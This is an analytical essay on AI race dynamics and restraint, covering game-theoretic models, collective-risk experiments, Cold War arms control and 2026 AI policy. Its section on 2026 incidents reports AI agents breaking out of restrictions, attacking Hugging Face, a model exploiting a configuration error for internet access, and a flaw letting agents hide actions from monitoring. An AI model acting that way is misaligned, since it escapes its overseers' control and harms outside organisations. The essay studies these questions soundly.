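The models make different assumptions about whether a rival can respond. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if a state doesn't, so he reaches the opposite result, that greater danger does nothing to stop a race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states can pause, but a state that cheats keeps its advantage because the other cannot change its decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival sees the cheating and speeds up too, so cheating soon leads to a joint race, though it takes longer if firms can hide new capabilities for a while. To sustain restraint, the danger then only has to make a joint race worse than joint pacing. If the rival can't respond, the danger also has to outweigh the gain from getting ahead, so alignment progress can end restraint that both sides would still prefer to keep.

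They also differ on whether joint development makes both sides richer. For Roussel and colleagues, the race decides who gets a prize of fixed size, so evenly matched states lose nothing by pausing together. Fudenberg and Koh assume that joint progress raises both firms' profits, which makes pacing costly when the danger is low. If a rival's progress hurt a firm almost as much as its own progress helped it, with *β* at 1.9 instead of 1, the lower boundary would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and pacing would still be possible after the hazard was cut from 0.7 to 0.4. Governments that care mostly about their relative power may be closer to this case than companies are. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

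The effect of alignment progress also depends on whether an extra racer adds danger. In the simpler game, suppose defeat is as bad as victory is good, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as defeat. If only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, a state whose rival is already building should join the race unless catastrophe is certain. If the loser will also finish its AI, and that AI could cause a catastrophe too, joining adds a second chance of disaster, and the state should stay out even without an agreement once the risk from each AI is above 11%. Alignment progress that brought the risk below 11% would then remove this reason for restraint.

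Most of these models leave out the pace of safety work. If danger is a single number, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues and the simpler game, alignment progress can only lower it, which makes racing more attractive. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan, safety improves with time, so slowing down gives safety work time to catch up. Gan finds that if safety did not improve with time, delay would only prolong the laboratories' exposure to dangerous systems, and they would not slow down even under a common rule. Very productive safety research can also reduce the value of delay, because it leaves less danger for another month of work to remove.

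## What rivals know about each other and about the danger

Most of the models so far assume that rivals can see each other's progress and agree about how dangerous a race would be. Real rivals have to guess at both, since they hide their best systems and even experts disagree widely about the risk. Better information about a rival makes an agreement easier to keep, but without an agreement it can make a race more dangerous.

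### A race in which knowledge does harm

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value from 0 to a maximum *µ* equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never finish an AI.

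A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With no information, a team doesn't know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with public information it knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

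| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Two teams that know nothing about capability both choose a safety level of *µ*/2*e*, or complete safety if *µ*/2*e* is more than 1. Each has an even chance of winning. A small cut in safety would raise that chance slightly but also make the team's AI more dangerous in the half of cases where the team was going to win anyway. The gain and the loss are equal at *µ*/2*e*.

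A team that knows its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a limit of 1. Weak teams take more risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise. Strong teams don't make up for this by being more careful. When enmity and *µ* are both 1, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of 0.5, the same as a team that knows nothing, and every weaker team chooses less. Weak teams that cut corners move their scores closer to those of strong teams, so a strong team loses more of its chance of winning with each increase in safety.

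When both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win. To overtake it, the laggard would have to choose a level below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.3 (a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5), so the laggard has no reason to go that low. If the leader took any more care, the laggard would overtake. With a gap of only 0.05, the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is 0.1, and a disaster is 90% likely.

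So private information is dangerous when both teams are weak, and public information is dangerous when they are close in capability. As *µ* grows, two teams are rarely both weak, but they are still fairly often close. Secrecy is therefore safer than openness when capability matters much more than cutting corners, while openness can be safer when enmity and *µ* are low, as in the last row of the table.

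### Two kinds of alignment progress in this model

The model has no separate parameter for alignment. The closest is *µ*, although this is an interpretation. When *µ* is high, a team gains little by neglecting safety, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches with a high *µ*.

Suppose alignment research halves the performance that a team gives up for any level of safety. In this model, that is equivalent to doubling *µ*, because the winner depends only on the size of capability differences relative to the performance given up for safety. At an enmity of 1, doubling *µ* from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 50% to zero with no information, from 67% to 33% with private information, and from 67% to 42% with public information. The research makes the race safer in all three cases, but it helps least with public information, when the teams know the most about each other.

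Research that makes carelessness less dangerous can make a disaster more likely. In the original model, a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose progress cut that chance to 75%, and cut the risk at every other safety level in proportion. Two teams with no information, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1 would then lower their safety level from 0.5 to about 0.17, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to about 63%. If progress halved the original danger, the teams would take no precautions and the chance of disaster would be 50% again. Only further progress would make the race safer than it was at the start. This is an extreme case of risk compensation, and it depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins.

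### When luck helps decide the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They keep the rest of the set-up, with two states as the competitors, but the state with the higher score now wins only with a certain probability. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

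Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* is decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is the limiting case in which *m* is infinite.

Publishing both states' capabilities can now either reduce or increase the danger. If the states learn that they are far apart, both can relax, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners to win. In the main numerical example, where enmity is 0.9 and *µ* is 1.44, private information is more dangerous when *m* is below about 6, and public information is more dangerous above that.

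States that know they are closely matched respond most to how decisive a small lead is. When a tiny advantage almost guarantees victory, each has a strong reason to take slightly less care than the other. As luck plays a larger part, cutting corners gains them little, and both quickly become more careful. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability reacts much less, because it expects to be behind and keeps taking risks even as the race becomes less decisive.

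The case for secrecy in highly decisive races is weaker than this may suggest. When the higher score always wins, the original formulas with the example's values give about a 49% chance of disaster whether information is private or public. Secrecy has a clearer advantage when enmity is 1 and *µ* is 2, where the chance is 33% with private information and 42% with public information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. These races are more dangerous regardless of what the states know, because a state's own care only partly protects it. If both states contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, states with no information take about 45% less care than when only the winner can cause a disaster, unless they were already taking the maximum care.

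### What past races show about secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War races. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between the 1970s and 1990, and its rivals did not start programmes in response. By contrast, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the two superpowers were close in the race, and the United States hurried its own delayed satellite into orbit within four months.

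Their example of harmful secrecy is the race for intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States then built quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. It had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. False beliefs may have started the race, but they cannot explain why the United States kept building after 1961.

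The development of the atomic bomb fits the results on decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important findings. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the American and British governments expected success, and secrecy and spending had increased together. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude from examples like this that openness is safer early in a race, when nobody knows what will work, and that secrecy may be safer near the end.

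That advice applies to rivals who have no agreement. Each state in these models chooses its safety level once, so it can use information to decide how hard to compete but not to reward restraint or punish cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could have a different effect if states could respond to each other.

### How long a firm can hide its progress

Fudenberg and Koh study that role in an extension of their model of racing and pacing. There, a firm deploys a new AI only after a fixed period, the deployment lag. Until then, the AI earns nothing, endangers nobody, and stays hidden from the rival.

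Suppose both firms have been pacing, and one secretly starts to develop at full speed. Its rival keeps to the slower pace until it finds out, then speeds up too. Because both firms are now moving at full speed, the cheater keeps the lead it gained. If safety work moves at half of full speed and the rival takes a year to find out, that lead is worth six months of full-speed work.

The lag matters at intermediate hazards, where firms may settle into either racing or pacing. Pacing can survive there only if the lag is shorter than a critical length. (At higher hazards it can survive any lag, and at lower ones it is impossible even without a lag.) With the profits, discount rate and ten-year time unit of the earlier example, and a constant hazard above the safety threshold, the critical lags are:

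| Hazard | Speed of safety work (*g*) | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.5 years |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 13 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 3 years |

As alignment progress lowers the hazard, firms need to see each other's work sooner to keep pacing. They could hide their systems from each other for years at a hazard of 0.9, but would have to reveal them within six months at 0.6. Faster safety work allows a longer delay. At a hazard of 0.7, raising its speed from 0.5 to 0.6 nearly triples the time firms can go without seeing each other's systems.

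Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory and track its unreleased systems. They give METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, as an example. If evaluators reported a sudden acceleration within weeks, a firm could build only a small lead before its rival responded. A firm could also benefit from admitting evaluators because its rival would be less worried that the firm was cheating, and so would have less reason to cheat.

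Evaluators cannot create restraint when firms have no motive for it, as at hazards below 0.5 in this example. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so two firms that expect each other to race will race no matter how much they can see.

The results of Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that the most dangerous thing two rivals can learn in a decisive race is that they are level. Firms that pace together are level, so an evaluator's report that reveals this may help firms that have already agreed on a pace but endanger firms that haven't. Firms could guard against this by agreeing on the pace first and having evaluators report only whether each firm is keeping to it.

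The assumption that hidden systems are harmless is also doubtful. METR published a report in May 2026 on the misalignment risks of AI agents that companies use internally. If such systems can cause a disaster before deployment, a firm that sprints in secret takes a risk before it earns anything, so cheating is less attractive than in the model. But its rivals would also face a danger they could not see.

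### Real safety and reassurance

Rivals can be wrong about the danger of a race as well as about each other. The terms they will accept depend on how dangerous they think a race would be, but if talks fail, what happens to them depends on the actual danger.

In the earlier bargain, cutting the race risk from 40% to 10% reduced the bargaining range from 37% to 5%. The range shrinks by the same amount if the risk stays at 40% but both sides come to believe it is 10%. If talks then fail, they have a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, not the 90% that they expect and that real progress would have given them. Each deal that false reassurance prevents therefore lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 95% to 60%.

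Overestimating the risk is much less harmful than underestimating it. If researchers cut the risk to 10% but both sides still believe it is 40%, the range stays at 37%, and if negotiations fail, they still have a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. They may wait longer than necessary for the benefits of AI.

### Problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that some real safety work could have much the same effect as false reassurance. Company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to allow deployment while it remains open. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may not notice it before deploying an AI. Solving the legible problems removes the leaders' reason to wait, which leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes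 that work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe.

His examples of problems that are legible to most AI companies include a model that says it wants to cause human extinction or helps terrorists build biological weapons. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate because people tend to dismiss the examples. His later list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the possibility that AI systems will be too poor at philosophy to be trusted with safety research, and the possibility that advanced AI could concentrate power by making coordination much easier.

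A small example shows when the argument works. Suppose an AI has a visible flaw that carries a 30% chance of catastrophe and a hidden flaw that carries a 20% chance. Each year, researchers have a 20% chance of fixing the hidden flaw. If they fix the visible flaw after one year and leaders deploy the AI at once, the risk is 16%. If the fix takes five years and leaders wait for it, the risk is about 7%, because researchers will probably have fixed the hidden flaw too. But if leaders deploy after one year with the visible flaw unfixed, the risk is 41%. With these numbers, the early fix raises the risk only if leaders would otherwise have been more than 73% likely to wait for the later fix.

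Dai's argument applies directly to agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has turned to public outreach, concentrates on the danger that a misaligned AI will take over. One reply under the post raises the question of what would happen to the institute's case for holding AI back after a breakthrough in alignment. The public and policymakers would see no reason to keep holding it back, even though many less visible dangers remained. A settlement based only on fear of misalignment could collapse in the same way, even if it was also preventing a war or a dangerous concentration of power.

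### Would leaders wait?

Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait for anyone to solve even the obvious problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Another expected competition to push leaders into deploying a system with a clearly demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophic problems. The Grok example is weak evidence about how leaders would treat such a system because, as a third commenter noted, the systems companies were releasing in 2025 were not very dangerous. Dai replied that his argument still holds if it is limited to problems that are likely to delay deployment. This narrower argument is easier to defend but covers less research.

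One commenter objected in more detail, calling the argument "far too simplified". The commenter argued that a poor model specification, the document that sets out how an AI should behave, would not make companies slow down. If good researchers stayed away, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, but with a worse specification. The commenter also argued that the most valuable time to work on a problem may be when it has just become visible, because researchers can then reproduce it in experiments and test solutions.

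Work on visible problems can also help solve hidden ones. Dai attributes this view to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who has argued that aligning current models builds the knowledge needed to align much stronger ones. Dai responds by asking whether there are still less visible problems that would be better to work on. Another reply suggests that the disagreement is partly about timing. Many researchers expect the dangers to become obvious to everyone as AI becomes more capable. If so, people will notice today's hidden problems before the most important decisions. Dai is more pessimistic, particularly about philosophical problems.

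These replies narrow Dai's argument. It is strongest when research solves the last problem delaying deployment and leaders are actually waiting for that solution. It does not apply to research that finds problems without solving them. One commenter noted that repeated failures to defend models against attack would support more cautious policies.

Dai thinks that making a hidden problem highly visible is almost as good as solving it. It may also help rivals reach a settlement, because it raises the risk they perceive without raising the real risk. That widens the bargaining range without making a failed negotiation more dangerous. This works only while the warnings are accurate enough for both sides to believe them.

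### When only the leader knows

The leader will often be the first to learn that alignment has become easier, because it has the most advanced systems to test. Suppose it has secretly found a method that cuts its own AI's risk from 40% to 10%, while the risk from the laggard's AI remains at 40%. With the earlier chances of winning and a 5% settlement risk, the leader now needs at least 66% of the resources to accept a settlement. The laggard still needs at least 19%, which leaves about 15% to bargain over.

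But a laggard that doesn't know about the method will think the leader would accept 44%. Suppose the laggard can make one final offer. The leader would accept 66% with or without the method, and that deal would be worth 0.32 to the laggard. An offer of 44% would leave the laggard with 0.53 if the leader had no method, but a leader with the method would refuse, leaving the laggard in a race worth 0.18 to it. The low offer is better for the laggard unless it thinks the leader is at least 60% likely to have the method. If it correctly puts the chance at 50%, it will make the low offer and the talks will fail half the time, even though a deal was always available.

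This is Fearon's problem of hidden information. The leader cannot solve it by announcing its discovery, because a leader that had discovered nothing would gain by making the same claim. It could prove its claim by publishing the method, but then the laggard's AI would be safer too. The laggard would demand more, and the range would shrink to 5%. The leader's share in an equal split of the range would fall from 74% to 69%. A selfish leader would therefore prefer to prove that the method works without sharing it, even though sharing it would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a race from 81% to 90%.

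Secret progress could also break an agreement that is already working. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms can see the safety threshold. If the leader alone knew that the threshold had risen, it could safely move ahead, but its rival would think it was cheating and might respond by racing. The leader would need to prove its progress before using it.

An embedded evaluator could help in both cases by testing the leader's system and confirming the result without revealing the method. But evaluators can test only for problems they know about, so a leader whose system passed every test could demand 66% in good faith and still be wrong about a danger that nobody yet knew how to detect.

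## Whether greater danger has produced more cooperation

The formal models differ on whether danger restrains rivals. Experiments, the history of arms control and the AI incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of how people behave when they face a shared danger.

### Games with a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues asked 30 groups of six students to raise €120 per group. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the group's fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached the target, the students kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a set chance of losing that money too. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the version with the highest chance of loss,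 explains that a successful fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so nobody got their contributions back.

If everyone paid an equal share of €20, the group would just reach the target:

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Each student keeps if all pay €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
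| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

Groups cooperated more when the danger was greater, as the first view predicts. But at 10%, the students were right not to pay, because they did better on average by keeping their money. At 90%, if everyone had paid an equal share, each student would have ended up with five times as much on average as if nobody had paid, but half the groups didn't raise enough. With only ten groups in each version, the difference between five successes and one could be luck, though the difference between five and none probably isn't.

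Knowing where the danger begins may matter more for cooperation than knowing how bad it is. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Half the groups knew that 150 chips would be enough. For the other half, the number could be anything from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel chose it after the students had bought their chips. Before buying, every student proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge.

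The groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss in 18 of 20 games. In each of the other two games, one member bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. The groups that did not know the threshold suffered the loss in all 20 games. Changing the loss from exactly €15 to anything between €10 and €20 made no significant difference.

The students' incentives explain the collapse. Suppose everyone knows that 150 chips are enough and the other nine students have bought 135. A student who skips the last 15 saves €6 but loses more than €15. If the threshold is uncertain, each chip above the hundredth lowers the chance of loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also earns the buyer €0.05, so a student who pays €1 for an expensive chip gets back only €0.20, although the group as a whole gets €2.

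Students who did not know the threshold also promised more and bought fewer chips than those who did. On average, they proposed a group target of about 167 chips, but their groups bought only about 79. Nearly four in five of these students bought fewer chips than they had pledged, while 98% of those who knew the threshold bought at least as many.

Uncertainty does not always have such a large effect. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated when the range of possible thresholds was narrow but not when it was wide. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold.

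Nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it becomes dangerous, so AI developers are in a similar position to the groups that failed. Alignment research that found this threshold could help them cooperate, even if it also showed that the danger was smaller than they had feared. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace themselves partly because both know where the threshold is.

### A race with a private risk

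Nobody in those games could win by beating the others. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 people online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced the company one step, or unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half steps and paid more in that round. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the company that got furthest won a prize worth far more than the payments from the rounds.

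Unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. For a winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference in how often players chose unsafe development. In theory, players had a reason to change, because two players who always choose unsafe development are in equilibrium at 60%, while at 90% the only equilibrium in the researchers' simplified game is for both to start safely and then copy the rival's last choice.

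Players responded more to each other. When a player was level with a rival and had just played safe, their odds of switching to unsafe development were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant in another version of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed.

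The experiment seems to support the third view, that danger does not stop a race. But a setback in it took everything from the winner and did not affect the loser, so neither player had a reason to fear the other's carelessness. AI rivals are in a race and also share the danger. Neither this experiment nor the climate games, which had a shared danger but no race, combined the two.

Applying the success rates from any of these games to states would be a mistake, because the participants played for small sums, knew the odds and answered to nobody. Governments can negotiate for months and add inspections and penalties, but they also face elections and lobbying, and they disagree about the odds. The comparisons between versions of a game are more useful, because similar people behaved differently when only one condition changed. The effect of an uncertain threshold is the most likely to apply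 to states, since it was very large and came from an incentive that governments share. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that countries behaved much like the students in their experiments when they agreed in Copenhagen in 2009 to limit global warming to 2°C but pledged cuts too small to meet that target.

### From the missile crisis to the test ban

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. Some messages between their leaders took many hours to arrive, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his final letter read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space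 and under water.

The best evidence that fear mattered is that the Soviet Union rejected almost the same treaty two months before the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and Britain proposed it in August 1962, alongside a complete ban on nuclear tests. Less than a year later, negotiators in Moscow agreed on the partial ban in only ten days.

But other things had changed too. The Soviet Union had finished a large series of tests, so it gave up less by stopping. Its quarrel with China had become public, and both superpowers wanted to keep China from getting the bomb. Kennedy told his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev would support action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg ties the treaty to a broader settlement over Germany, in which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons.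 Public anger about radioactive fallout had been growing since the mid-1950s, and test ban talks had begun in 1958. The crisis probably sped up an agreement that both sides already had several other reasons to want.

The agreement also required little of the superpowers. They could still test underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Allowing underground tests also let them avoid their longest dispute, over how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept on its territory. The scare over Cuba encouraged an arms build-up as well as cooperation. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force over the following years, partly so that it would never again have to back down as it had in Cuba.

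The missile crisis is a popular example partly because agreements followed it, which was not true of every dangerous period. In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing after a pause of almost three years. In November 1983, one of the tensest months of the later Cold War, the Soviet Union walked out of talks on medium-range missiles because American missiles were arriving in Europe.

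A real accident, the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, produced a quicker response. Sweden detected the radiation before the Soviet Union admitted that anything had happened. By September governments had adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to report such accidents and the other covering emergency help. They didn't adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it relied on countries reviewing each other's reports, not on penalties. Chernobyl is consistent with Tan's prediction that warning shots will fail to stop an AI race, but it also suggests that an accident can quickly persuade governments to share warnings.

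### Two disputes over missile defence

Like alignment, anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are a protective technology, meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Both Cold War superpowers were developing them in the 1960s. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

One reason to limit missile defences is that they could make a first strike more tempting. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and its enemy has enough interceptors to stop 100. If the country fired first, the interceptors would barely matter. But if the enemy destroyed 900 of the missiles in a surprise attack, the interceptors might stop all the rest. The threatened country would therefore want more missiles to compensate. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put a similar argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. Kosygin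 found it strange to object to weapons that saved lives, but his government later came to accept limits.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the clearest case of rivals agreeing to remain exposed to a shared danger because they thought protection would make their relationship less stable. But the United States and the Soviet Union also had other reasons to sign. Interceptors were expensive and decoys could fool them, so neither side gave up much. In 1969 the US Senate had come within one vote of blocking the American system. Both sides also kept competing after the treaty by putting several warheads on each missile. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller countries such as North Korea.

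At Reykjavik in October 1986, the promise of a defence prevented a much larger deal. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed halving their long-range nuclear weapons within five years and even abolishing all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine work on its planned space-based defences, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

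Both leaders made arguments that resemble current ones about alignment. Reagan thought that a shield would make disarmament easier, because a country that had one would have less to fear from cheating. He offered to share the system. Gorbachev did not believe him, and replied that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. He feared that a shield would let the United States threaten his country without risking retaliation.

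Historians disagree about how close the two leaders came to an agreement. Many of Reagan's advisers and allies were horrified by the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons, so a deal might have collapsed later. Some also argue that SDI got the Soviet Union to negotiate. But the defence did not exist at the time, and it never became the shield Reagan had imagined. Soviet scientists had told Gorbachev that they could defeat such a shield far more cheaply than the Americans could build it. In February 1987 he stopped requiring limits on SDI as part of a deal on medium-range missiles, and the two countries signed a treaty banning those missiles that December. An agreement became possible when he worried less about SDI, even though nobody had agreed to limit it.

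### Where missile defence differs from alignment

Missile defence protects its owner from a rival's attack, which makes the rival less able to deter the owner. An alignment method instead reduces the chance of an accident that could ruin both countries, whichever of them uses it. The analogy with the ABM Treaty therefore gives rivals no reason to limit alignment research.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that developing it can itself cause a catastrophe, whereas the superpowers could build thousands of warheads and avoid one as long as nobody used them. Mutual deterrence is therefore less reassuring in an AI race, and a limit on development would do more good. Such a limit may also be harder to verify, because satellites could count missile silos and large radars but cannot show what a data centre is training.

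The SDI analogy works better for what the leader can do with an aligned AI. If reliable control of a powerful AI would let one country find the other's submarines or disable its missiles, the laggard would have as much reason to fear that control as Gorbachev had to fear SDI. Offering to share the alignment method would not remove the fear unless the laggard could also match the AI's military uses. Reykjavik also suggests that an expected breakthrough can affect talks years before anyone knows whether it will work.

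### How companies reacted to the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, repeatedly broke out of their developers' restrictions. In the most serious case, agents that OpenAI was testing in July attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These incidents did far less harm than Chernobyl, but they made loss of control easier for companies and governments to imagine.

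OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

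These pauses are some evidence against the claim that danger never slows a race. But they were short, and the second ended once the company was satisfied with its repairs. The first view would predict roughly this, because better safeguards removed the reason for restraint. A pause for repairs should also end this way if the repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this.

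On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Both companies could admit evaluators without falling behind, but neither promised to slow down while its rivals carried on.

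The White House accord of 29 September followed a similar pattern. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Auditors could make a later limit on speed easier to enforce, but the accord does not require anyone to slow down.

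### What the two governments agreed

Washington and Beijing announced their AI dialogue and incident channel in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The subject is "Super Intelligence" in the American text and AI in the Chinese one. The Straits Times reported that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest but useful step, since shared tests could help the two sides agree on at what point models become dangerous.

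The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit is vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Bessent first said it covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered "major" operations, which would leave out many decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

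By late November, the responses to the danger differed widely in how much they required of anyone:

| Measure | What it requires | Force |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Stopping some training while it improved safeguards | Self-imposed, now over |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's pledges | Admitting outside evaluators | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary |
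| US–China dialogue and channel | Exchanging views and reporting serious incidents | Government agreement with no limit on development |
| Understanding on military AI | Keeping humans involved in military decisions | Spoken, with no known means of enforcement |
| American chip rule of 16 November | Restricting China's remote access to advanced chips | Legally binding |

The only legally binding measure here restricts the rival. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent has also cited the danger as a reason to race. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Tan's model predicts this response from a state that trusts its own AI more than its rival's.

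### Other explanations for the cooperation

Fear of losing control may explain the agreements between the two governments less well than trade does. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, that China needed to stop a spiral of American export controls and saw its relationship with Trump as the best way to do it. At the same summit, the leaders promised more cooperation on AI and drug control but announced no major breakthrough. An AI dialogue that sets no limits lets both governments show that relations are improving while giving up little.

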